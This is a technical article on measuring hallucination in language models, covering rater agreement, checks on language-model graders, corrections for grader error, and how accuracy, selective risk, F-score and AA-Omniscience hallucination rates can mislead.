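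Correlated disagreements can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a study like this one double-grades 440 replies, 20 for each of 22 questions, and disagreements on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The standard adjustment divides the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 66 independent replies. Evaluators with a fixed budget should therefore spread double-grading across more questions, with fewer replies to each.

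Full Fact also scored answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A study like this needs to report agreement separately for each criterion, because an average would hide differences between them. Two raters could easily agree that a date is wrong but disagree about whether an answer on asylum policy is balanced.

### What counts as good agreement

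Researchers often call a kappa above 0.60 acceptable and one above 0.80 strong. The first cut-off goes back to a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who labeled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of research on how consistently doctors read scans, found that most studies use this scale, even though Landis and Koch described it as arbitrary. Mary McHugh later proposed a stricter scale, in which values from 0.60 to 0.79 are only "moderate".

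*Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a discussion of a laboratory test for kidney disease, repeats McHugh's reason for the stricter scale, which is that calling 61% agreement substantial would be misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. That is a good reason to require higher agreement, but a kappa of 0.61 isn't the same as 61% agreement. With the chance agreement in the three-grade example, it would correspond to raw agreement of 75%. The raters would still disagree on one reply in four, which is a problem if the result depends on small differences.

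No fixed kappa cut-off can work for every test, because the gap between two raters' scores can be large or small at the same kappa. In the example, kappa is 0.84, which passes even the stricter cut-off, but A would report that 37% of the attempted answers were wrong and B would report 41%. If the 15 disagreements between non-answer and wrong had split eight to seven instead of 12 to three, kappa would have been practically the same, but the error rates would have been only about one point apart. Disagreements in opposite directions tend to cancel out, so a consistent difference between raters distorts the score more than carelessness does.

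A more useful check is to calculate the final score separately from each rater's grades and see whether the conclusion changes. A four-point gap between raters' scores wouldn't matter much for two models as far apart as ChatGPT and LLaMA were in the test by Sun and colleagues. But it could easily reverse the order of two models whose error rates are three points apart, especially if different people graded them.

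A low kappa may come from an ambiguous question or labelling rule rather than from poor rating, in which case training the raters more won't help. Among the pairs of tasks for AI agents, the researchers agreed less often on those built around an ambiguous request than on those with clear-cut criteria.

### When both raters are wrong

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) describes an unusually clear case of two raters who agreed closely and were both wrong. The researchers tested what chatbots do when a question leaves out something essential. They wrote a second version of each of 142 factual questions, removing the main subject but keeping the same reference answer. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the second version is usually to ask which chief the user means.

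Five openly available models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia answered both versions, producing 1,420 factual replies. Another 4,200 replies came from opinion questions, tests of gender stereotypes, and tests of how models treat different kinds of users. Two of the researchers each graded about half of the 5,620 replies, and both graded a stratified sample of 600. The grading sheets hid the model and the version of the question, but the raters could tell from the wording when something was missing.

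Only 120 of the 600 double-graded replies counted toward agreement on correctness. The raters gave the same grade to 92.5% of those 120. Kappa was 0.853, which would pass any of the usual cut-offs, and its margin of error is about 0.09 either way by the formula above.

The written rules counted a reply that only asked for clarification as an abstention, but the raters had been marking such replies incorrect. The sample of 120 included 19 of them, and both raters had marked all 19 incorrect. Changing all 19 to abstentions for both raters would leave raw agreement at 92.5%, because the raters would still agree on every one.

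Sadi and colleagues found the problem when they compared the grades with the rules before the final analysis. With the help of an AI assistant, they reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal wording, and regraded 247 of them as abstentions. Replies that also offered an answer kept their grades. Of the 247 regraded replies, 238 were responses to the incomplete questions.

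The published counts allow an estimate of how the mistake would have changed the results. The models gave 710 replies to the incomplete questions. After the correction, 471 of these counted as attempted answers, and 245 of those were wrong, giving the reported error rate of 52.0%. Before the correction, the 238 clarifications and refusals also counted as attempts, and nearly all of them were marked wrong.

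| Replies to incomplete questions | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-answers | 1 | 239 |
| Attempted answers | 709 | 471 |
| Wrong answers | up to 483 | 245 |
| Error rate among attempted answers | up to 68% | 52.0% |

The true error rate before correction would have been a little under 68%, because the raters had marked a few of the 238 replies correct. Even if they had marked 20 correct, it would have been 65%. So the mistake inflated the rate by roughly 13 to 16 points.

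The original grades would have distorted the main comparison even more. The error rate on the complete questions was 39.1% after the correction and would have been about 40% before it, since only nine of those grades changed. Leaving out the subject raised the error rate by about 13 points, but the original grades would have shown an increase of 25 to 28 points.

Using the original grades would also have hidden the study's most encouraging result. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. Wrong answers made up 34.5% of replies to these questions, compared with 38.5% for complete ones. Under the original grades, the models would have appeared to answer almost every incomplete question and to get about two-thirds of them wrong.

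The corrected results still show that missing information makes the answers worse. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it went from right to wrong 97 times when the subject was missing, and from wrong to right 20 times. The wording of the wrong answers gave users little warning. Three-quarters of them had no hedge, and those to incomplete questions were hedged about as often as the others (27.3% against 22.3%).

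The raters' first attempt at grading hedges gave a kappa of only 0.498. They reread the definitions and graded that column again, as their plan allowed, and this time they agreed on all 359 replies. The perfect score is hard to interpret because they had already seen the replies. A fresh sample would have been a better test of whether the definitions were clear.

The questions had another fault that rater agreement could not reveal. Fourteen of the 142 came from multiple-choice exams and referred to answer options that the models were not given, as in "Which of the following...". When models attempted the complete versions of these questions, the raters marked 91.8% of the answers wrong. Without the fourteen questions, the error rates fall to 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% for incomplete ones.

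Agreement between raters measures reliability, which is whether different people would give the same grades. Validity, which is whether the grades mean what they are supposed to mean, needs separate checks. Sadi and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of grades with the categories in the rules before any analysis. In their case, a simple count would have revealed the problem, because almost no responses received the non-answer grade in a study about asking for clarification.

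Evaluators can also mix in replies whose correct grade they already know, including at least one of each difficult kind, to check the raters' accuracy. Someone other than the raters needs to choose these grades, or the same misunderstanding could affect both the known grades and the raters' grades.

A third check is to review some replies on which the raters agree. Step 7 of the procedure covers only disagreements, so it would have missed all 19 shared errors, which made up 17% of the 111 replies on which the two raters agreed. A reviewer who knew the rules and looked at just 20 of the 111 would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Rarer errors require a larger sample. The reviewer would have to read about 150 replies to have a 95% chance of finding a shared error that affects 2% of agreed grades.

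## Using a language model as the grader and checking it

Running SimpleQA on ten models produces more than 43,000 replies, so a language model usually assigns the grades and people check a sample of them. Like any rater, the grader makes mistakes, and these go into the score uncorrected unless someone measures them.

### What the grader receives and returns

An automatic grader usually receives the grading rules with some worked examples, then the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a label. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon's main grader was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, using a version of the SimpleQA prompt. Moon listed up to five other acceptable names beside each reference answer. The prompt asks for one of three letters, and Moon took the one the grader gave the highest probability. This matched the grade the model wrote out for 95 of 96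 trial replies.

If the tested model's output includes reasoning, the evaluator should remove it before grading, since the model may mention several wrong names there that are not its final answer.

A program then has to read the label, which is sometimes missing or unreadable. In that case, the program used in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a keyword on the first line. If it found none, it recorded the reply as wrong and flagged it for later review. Without the flag, every garbled verdict would add to the hallucination count unnoticed.

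Moon also wrote a string-matching grader. It marks a reply as a non-answer if the first sentence contains any of ten phrases, such as "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown". It marks any other reply as correct if it contains the reference answer or a listed alias as a whole phrase, and as wrong otherwise.

Ordinary replies can easily defeat such a rule:

- "24 June 1896" is wrong if the reference answer is "June 24, 1896" and nobody listed the other order.
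- "W. Weghorst" is wrong unless someone thought to list the initial.
- "It was Virgil van Dijk, not Wout Weghorst" is correct, because it contains the right name.
- "Wout Weghorst, almost unknown in Argentina, scored twice" is a non-answer, because of the word "unknown".
- "I have no record of that match" is wrong, because it contains none of the ten phrases.

Adding more aliases and phrases helps with some of these cases but makes accidental matches more likely. A language model can recognize that two differently written dates are the same and that a sentence rejects the name it mentions. But nobody can predict exactly how it will grade a given reply, so someone has to check its grades.

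### How test builders have checked their graders

Wei and colleagues informally checked 300 of SimpleQA's graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. That is less than 1%, although with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In their audit of the questions, the grader rejected 15 of the human trainer's correct answers, or about 1.6%. The rate could differ for chatbots, which write longer replies than trainers do.

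For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for grading problems more systematically. They collected replies from several models, had the original SimpleQA grader grade each one ten times at a high temperature (2.0), and read the replies whose ten grades differed most. In these replies they found the four confusing patterns that led them to write a new grading prompt.

The high temperature reveals uncertainty that a single grade would hide. Suppose the grader gives "correct" a 90% probability and "wrong" 10%. At temperature 0, it would choose "correct" every time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and two or three of the ten grades would probably be "wrong". If the grader gave "correct" a 99.9% probability, the odds at temperature 2 would be about 32 to 1, and most such replies would get the same grade all ten times.

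Repeated grading is a good way to find borderline replies and unclear instructions, but it can't show how often the grader is right, because a grader can give the same wrong grade every time. Similarly, averaging three grades, as Cheng and colleagues do in FACTS, reduces random variation in the score but doesn't remove mistakes that all three grades share.

### A model grader and a string-matching rule on the same replies

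Measuring a grader's accuracy requires replies that a person has labeled without seeing the grader's verdicts. Moon labeled 300 replies this way, and a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude labeled the same ones. Their labels matched on 97.3% of the replies, and Moon settled the eight differences. The table shows each grader's agreement with the settled labels, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
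|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, the main grader | 97.1% (0.95) | 86.7% (0.79) |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 95.4% (0.93) | 83.3% (0.75) |
| String-matching rule | 83.8% (0.74) | 10.0% (−0.23) |

The main grader mislabeled seven of the 240 random replies, so its true accuracy is probably between 94% and 99%. It agreed with the settled labels about as often as Moon and Claude initially agreed with each other. All 240 replies came from one prompt, which gave the scoring rule with a 75% threshold and had no "I abstain" line, so the grader's accuracy may differ on replies to other prompts.

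Moon chose the 60 disputed replies because the main grader and the rule gave them different grades. This selection makes every grader look worse, and the rule look useless, because it excludes the easy replies that both grade correctly and leaves only replies on which at most one of the two can be right. The main grader matched the label on 52, the rule matched it on six, and neither matched it on two.

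The two samples are consistent if the main grader and the rule disagree on about 17% of ordinary replies and are right on about 99% of the rest. The rule's accuracy would then be 0.17 × 10% + 0.83 × 99%, or roughly 84%, which matches the random sample. This is approximate because the disputed replies came from a wider range of prompts. Disputed replies are useful for deciding which of two graders to trust and for finding out what goes wrong, but they shouldn't be included in an accuracy figure, at least without weighting. Pooling all 300 replies would give the rule an accuracy of 69%.

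Most of Moon's main conclusions did not change when the string-matching rule was used as the grader. All 12 models still scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have by always abstaining. The two conclusions that changed were both about how models choose which questions to decline.

Under the main grader, models answered an average of 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Under the rule, they answered 3.2 points less often when it was above.

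The other compared a model's own choice of questions to decline with a choice based on asking it separately, "Do you know the answer to this question?" Moon hypothesized that the model's own choice would throw away more correct answers. The main grader's results didn't support this, but the rule's did. However, the rule found so few non-answers that it allowed the comparison for only four of the 12 models. It recognized a non-answer only when the model declared in its first sentence that it was abstaining, which most models hardly ever did.

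The language models' better agreement is a good reason to prefer their version of these two results. But Moon treats both results as fragile, and notes that nobody has tested whether the two language-model graders would reach the same conclusions on the full set of replies. Even a good grader can't settle a very close comparison. In another part of the study, changing the grades of two or three of each model's 500 replies would have erased the difference between two methods of abstaining.

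### Where the errors gather

Much of the difficulty in grading is telling a non-answer from a wrong answer, especially when a reply denies the premise of the question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, studied these replies by asking 27 models about things added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, which should have been too recent for the models to know. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is four, but Qwen3 32B replied that the armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide none.

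The grader, a version of Google's Gemma 4, receives the question and the reply but no reference answer. It decides whether the tested model abstained, denied that the thing asked about exists, or answered. Three students independently labeled 70 of the replies, and the grader matched the majority label on 96% of them. That is impressive, since the students often disagreed with one another (average kappa 0.57). However, the sample contained equal numbers of the grader's three labels, so 96% isn't an estimate of the grader's accuracy on the whole test.

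The disagreements were mostly about replies that both abstain and deny. For example, a model might say that the context doesn't contain the answer and then add that copper barrels aren't part of the standard game. The grading prompt counts this as a denial, but it counts a reply as an abstention if the model says only that it would need to know whether copper barrels exist. Two other language models regraded 1,008 replies and agreed with Gemma on 92.8% and 86.8% of them. They also differed from Gemma mainly on the mixed replies, which they often graded as abstentions.

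Denials are common enough to change the results. When the models had no documents to consult, they abstained on 17.1% of the questions on average. Counting denials as abstentions would raise that to 49.5%. When denials are kept separate, letting a model reason before answering significantly reduced abstention in eight of 13 models and increased it in none. When denials are counted as abstentions, reasoning reduced abstention in three models and increased it in five. A grader that often confused denials with abstentions could therefore reverse the finding, even if it graded nearly everything else correctly.

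Kazei had the same problem drawing the line with a much smaller grader. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 questions and then graded its own answers as correct, refusal or wrong. Google's Deep Research, which can search the web, graded them again under the same rule. The two agreed on 682 answers (87.0%, with a kappa of 0.78) and disagreed on the other 102.

| Qwen3-1.7B's grade | Deep Research's grade | Replies |
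|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 45 |
| refusal | wrong | 38 |
| wrong | refusal | 11 |
| wrong | correct | 7 |
| correct | refusal | 1 |

In 83 of the 102 disagreements, Deep Research marked the answer "wrong" where Qwen, the smaller model, had been more lenient. As a result, the share of wrong answers is 59.6% according to Deep Research and 51.3% according to Qwen. Kazei attributes the largest group of disagreements to Qwen accepting partial matches with the reference answer.

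The second-largest group is again about refusals. When the model replied that there was no 2025 film called *Mickey 17* as of its knowledge cutoff in 2023, Qwen counted the reply as a refusal, which is defensible because the reply mentions a cutoff. But two other grades seem inconsistent with each other. Qwen counted as a refusal the claim that there was no US Treasury secretary as of January 2025, but it marked a reply wrong for denying that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*.

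Kazei had also asked Claude to grade 30 of the replies, and Claude agreed with Qwen on all 30. If Claude had disagreed with Qwen as often as Deep Research did, the chance of this would have been less than 2%, so Claude was probably more lenient than Deep Research. Even with no disagreements in 30 replies, the true disagreement rate between Claude and Qwen could be up to about 10%.

### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

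Asking another model to regrade the replies is easy, and many studies report how often the two graders agree. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether web search makes models less willing to abstain, compared three graders. Pairs of graders agreed on 89.4% of judgments about whether an answer was correct and 92.3% about whether a model had abstained. They agreed with human annotators less often, 84% of the time.

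The graders weren't very independent. Two of the three were versions of Meta's Llama 4, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, had also generated the replies used in the comparison. Models from one family share much of their training, and even unrelated models are trained on many of the same web pages. Graders given the same prompt also tend to make the same errors where its instructions are ambiguous.

A little arithmetic shows how much agreement can hide. Suppose that two graders only have to decide whether a reply is wrong. Let d be the share of replies on which they disagree and s the share on which they make the same mistake. Each disagreement is one error by one of the graders, and each shared mistake is an error by both, so their error rates add up to

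d + 2s.

Comparing the graders measures how often they disagree (d), but not how often they make the same mistake (s). If they disagree on 2.5% of replies and never make the same mistake, their average error rate is 1.25%. If they also make the same mistake on another 5%, their average error rate is 6.25%, though they still agree on 97.5% of replies.

Graders sometimes share a mistake because the reference answer is wrong. An early version of Kazei's test asked for the half-life of the muon, a subatomic particle, and gave the answer as 2.197 microseconds. That is the muon's average lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. Any grader that followed the instructions would have marked the right answer wrong, so comparing several graders would not have revealed the error. A separate check of the reference answers caught it.

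Using graders from different companies reduces some of the risk. Thakur and colleagues averaged three graders from different families when they scored accuracy, so that no model's score depended only on a grader from its own family. They still found that two of the graders had a small bias toward models from their own families. Disagreement between graders helps find replies that a person should read, but agreement can't replace human labels.

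### Correcting the count for grader error

An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true share of wrong answers from the measured share. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose the grader catches 93% of wrong answers and also marks 3% of all other replies wrong. If w is the true share of wrong answers, the measured share is

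0.93w + 0.03(1 − w) = 0.03 + 0.90w.

Subtracting 0.03 from the measured share and dividing by 0.90 therefore gives w. A measured share of 10% becomes 0.07/0.90, or about 7.8%, and a measured share of 4% becomes 0.01/0.90, or about 1.1%.

| Measured share wrong | Estimated true share | False alarms among replies marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 100% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 74% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 28% |
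| 20% | 18.9% | 12% |
| 40% | 41.1% | 4% |
| 60% | 63.3% | 2% |

The grader overstates true error rates below 30% and understates those above it. At 30%, its misses and false alarms cancel out. The distortion matters most for the best models. Two models measured at 4% and 10% seem to differ by a factor of two and a half, but their estimated true rates differ by a factor of seven. If the measured rate is below 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the false-alarm rate used in it was too high for this set of replies or chance played a part.

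The correction assumes that the evaluator knows both error rates precisely, which takes a lot of labeling. If people checked 300 replies that weren't wrong and the grader had marked nine of them wrong, the measured false-alarm rate would be 3%, but the actual rate could be from 1.6% to 5.6%. If the grader then marked 10% of all replies wrong, the true share would be between about 5% and 9%, and if it marked 4% wrong, the true share would be between 0% and 2.6%. The human labels also have to be right, because the correction doesn't remove mistakes that the grader and the labeler both make.

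The formula also makes a less obvious assumption, that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Its 3% covers both correct answers and non-answers, but non-answers are harder to grade. Suppose the grader marks 1% of correct answers and 8% of non-answers as wrong, and still catches 93% of wrong answers. Two models each answer 5% of the questions wrong, but one declines another 5% and the other declines 65%. The grader would report about 6% wrong for the first and 10% for the second, so the more cautious model would look much worse. The formula would turn these figures into 3.3% and 7.9%, when both should be 5%.

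The solution is to estimate how often the grader mistakes each grade for each of the others, then solve for the shares of correct answers, refusals and hallucinations together. This takes more labels because each true grade needs its own error rates.

Moon used a simpler correction that doesn't use error rates from other models. For each model, Moon compared the scores from human labels and automatic grades on the same 20 random replies, and added the average difference to the model's overall score. The best of the 12 scores at the 75% threshold fell from −0.23 to −0.38, and all 12 stayed below 0. But 20 replies is a very small sample. A wrong answer loses three points at that threshold, so changing one of the 20 from a non-answer to a wrong answer lowers the corrected score by 0.15, as much as the entire drop.

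### A checking routine

For a three-grade test, the most useful check is to have people label a random sample of each model's replies from each automatic grade, without seeing the grade or the model's name. Sampling only the replies marked wrong would reveal false alarms but not the wrong answers that the grader missed.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies and people check 50 from each grade.

| Automatic grade | Replies | Checked | Found to be wrong | Estimated wrong answers |
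|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 50 | 1 | 14 |
| Non-answer | 200 | 50 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |

The estimated total is 106 wrong answers, compared with the grader's count of 100. The counts are close only because 20 false alarms nearly cancel 26 misses. This method estimates the model's error rate directly, so it doesn't matter whether the grader makes different mistakes on other models.

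The largest group usually needs the most labels, even though it looks the most reliable. If the grader marks 700 replies correct and a check of 50 finds one wrong answer, the full 700 could plausibly contain anywhere from almost none to about 75 wrong answers. Checking 200 and finding four would narrow the range to roughly 4 to 35.

The evaluator should publish the full table of automatic and human grades for each model, and the grader's exact version, prompt and settings. If the version, prompt or settings change, the evaluator can first run the new grader on the replies that people have already labeled, which costs almost nothing.

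When a grader scores new models, it needs a check against new human labels, because the models may phrase their replies differently. After training some models to abstain, Moon checked the main grader again, and it matched the labels on 89 of 100 replies. Moon had deliberately chosen half of those replies from difficult kinds, so the drop from 97.1% isn't all due to the new models. Thakur and colleagues found that some recent model families, such as Qwen3.5, often deny a question's premise where others admit that they don't know. A grader checked only on plain admissions of ignorance would then have to score many more of the replies that are hardest to grade.

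## Turning the three counts into a score

Grading produces counts of correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers, which most published results combine into one or two percentages. The choice of denominator can change which model looks better, and it gives "hallucination rate" at least three meanings.

In OpenAI's 2025 summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA. Both models are old, but they behave so differently that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

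| Model | Correct | Non-answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |

The figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, so they differ somewhat from those given for the later experiment in which Kalai and colleagues told models never to abstain.

### The measures and their fractions

Let C, W and N be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers, and let Q be the number of questions, so that Q = C + W + N.

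| Measure | Fraction | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/Q | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | W/Q | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | (C + W)/Q | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy given an attempt | C/(C + W) | 46% | 24% |
| Selective risk | W/(C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| F-score | 2C/(Q + C + W) | 29.7% | 24.1% |
| Correct minus wrong | 100 × (C − W)/Q | −4 | −51 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | W/(W + N) | 33% | 99% |

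o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy and has twice the coverage, though the extra coverage is only an advantage if the additional answers are correct. gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on every other measure, usually by a lot.

Kalai and colleagues call the error rate the "rate of hallucination", and it is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis would get 33% from the same replies, and dividing by attempted answers would give 54%. All three figures are valid, but a reader who saw 26% in one paper and 54% in another could conclude that the second paper's model was twice as bad, even if both papers tested the same model.

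Selective risk is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Multiplying it by coverage gives the error rate over all questions: 0.48 × 0.54 = 0.26. Selective risk needs to appear with coverage, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest would have a selective risk of zero.

The difference in coverage also makes the selective risks of 54% and 76% hard to compare directly. If o4-mini had answered only the 48% of questions it was surest about, its selective risk might have been much lower. To find out, an evaluator would have to record the model's confidence in each answer and compare the two models at equal coverage.

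### The F-score and its loophole

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number for SimpleQA, so they took the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given an attempt. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Here the reciprocals are Q/C and (C + W)/C, so

F = 2 / (Q/C + (C + W)/C) = 2C / (Q + C + W).

In words, it is twice the number of correct answers, divided by questions plus attempts. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that is 44/(100 + 48), or 29.7%.

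Now suppose that the model is about to decline a question, but could guess with a chance q of being right. Guessing adds one attempt and, on average, q correct answers. It raises the expected F-score if

2(C + q)/(Q + C + W + 1) > 2C/(Q + C + W).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves q > C/(Q + C + W), which is half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues, who thank Kalai for pointing out the problem, show that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. The threshold is actually half the model's current F-score, so it can't exceed 50%, and weaker models gain from less likely guesses. For most models the threshold is far below 50%. It is about 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2% in their tests, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 4% chance of being right.

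The F-score can also change very little when wrong answers increase. When GPT-5-mini had to answer every question, its wrong answers more than tripled, but its F-score, calculated from the counts given earlier, fell only from 23.4% to 22.0%. It fell because about 9% of the added answers were right, a little below the threshold of 12%. If one in six of the added answers had been right, the F-score would have risen to about 26%, even though the model would have answered more than 70% of the questions wrong.

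Two very different models can also have the same F-score. In Wei and colleagues' example, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. So does a model that gets 19% of all questions right and 80% of those it attempts. The first gives a wrong answer to 70% of the questions and the second to about 5%.

### Subtracting wrong answers

A penalised score is (C − kW)/Q, where k is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. The right k depends on how confident a model should be before it answers. Wei and colleagues say this score avoids the F-score's loophole, but call the choice of penalty somewhat arbitrary.

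Two models tie when the penalty k equals the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. In the example, o4-mini has 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so they tie when k is 2/49, or about 0.04. At any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

The AA-Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, sets k at 1 and multiplies the result by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many correct answers as wrong ones. Partly correct answers count only toward Q, the total.

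Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth on their 2025 list of 36 models because only three scored above 0. They add that no real model came close to refusing everything. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

### How the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can mislead

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that aren't correct. Partly correct answers count only in the denominator. The rate is meant to separate a model's willingness to guess from its knowledge by measuring how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one.

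The rate is useful, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. For example, two invented models are each asked 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Non-answer | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% | 70 |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | 60% | −10 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A despite giving three times as many wrong answers, because the rate only counts questions the model failed to answer correctly. Model B gave wrong answers to 30 of 80 such questions (37.5%), and Model A to 10 of 20 (50%).

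Jackson and colleagues' first results show something similar with real models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of all questions. Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, so it got about 39% of all questions wrong. About 58% of Haiku's clearly right or wrong answers were therefore wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's. A user had slightly more reason to doubt an answer from Haiku, even though its hallucination rate was less than half of Grok 4's.

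Jackson and colleagues class Haiku as a model with lower knowledge and higher reliability, and suggest that such models may suit systems that can look things up. This is sensible if an "I don't know" triggers a search, because Haiku would trigger one much more often. But the extra searches wouldn't make the answers Haiku gives without searching more trustworthy.

The rate can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose Model A learns the answers to five of the ten questions it used to decline. It now has 85 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 5 non-answers, so its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67% even though it makes no new errors. If it instead starts refusing 40 questions it could have answered correctly, its rate drops to 10/60, or 17%.

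Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often the model answers wrongly when it should have declined or admitted ignorance. This treats every wrong answer as one the model should have known not to give. But a model could be 90% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, with exactly the right level of confidence, and get 90 right. Most people would want it to answer all 100, yet its hallucination rate would be 100%, because all ten of its failures are wrong answers rather than refusals.

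### AA-Omniscience results in late 2026

The current version of the test, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort and with its default fallback setting, leads on accuracy (79%) and Net Score (67). The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, about 12% of all questions. Its selective risk is therefore about 13% if partly correct answers are left out, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

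Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's two newest models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The other two Gemini figures are from the test's results page.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
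| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Only Fable 5.2 is more accurate, so GPT-6.2 Astra must get a large share of the questions right. Without its exact accuracy, we can only calculate a lower limit on its wrong answers. Its accuracy is below 79%, so it answers at least 12% of the questions incorrectly.

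Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon differ because they come from different effort settings. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a figure that matches the medium setting, while the October announcement used the high setting. Carbon probably attempts more of the questions it can't answer when it reasons for longer, but the rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

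Voss also writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which confuses a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly with a share of all questions. According to the article, Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55%, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%. Carbon therefore gives a wrong answer to at most about one question in 43, so the confusion makes it look worse than it is.

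A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort.

Comparisons over time need the same care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a partial reversal, because the September figures come from an older version of the test. Removing questions that a model always got right wouldn't have changed its rate, since correct answers aren't in the denominator. But Artificial Analysis also added new questions and rewrote faulty ones, which could have moved the rate either way.

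The hallucination rate also affects a model's place on the firm's overall Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The 48-point gap in hallucination rate between GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon at high effort therefore gives Carbon a 2.4-point advantage on the index, which can change the ranking when the leading models are a point or two apart.

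At the top of the table, this combination can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 gave the right answer to one more question in every hundred, where it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the overall index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), lowering the index by 0.14 points. The net loss is trivial, but a correct answer shouldn't lower a score at all. The Net Score would rise by one point.

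### Which measure to use

Each measure suits a different practical question.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many of these facts can the model produce? | Accuracy, preferably with an instruction to always answer |
| How often will it give an answer at all? | Coverage |
| It has given an answer. How likely is that answer to be wrong? | Selective risk |
| If people ask it 1,000 questions like these, how many false answers will they get? | Error rate |
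| When it can't give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
| Which model is best if an error costs k times what a correct answer is worth? | Penalised score |

The table leaves out the F-score because few, if any, decisions seem to depend on it. It is now mainly useful for comparing results with older SimpleQA results.

A hospital choosing a model to answer staff questions would probably look first at selective risk and coverage. A company that sends a question to a search engine whenever the model says "I don't know" would care more about the AA-Omniscience rate, because questions the model answers wrongly never reach the search engine. Accuracy may be enough for someone who checks every answer.

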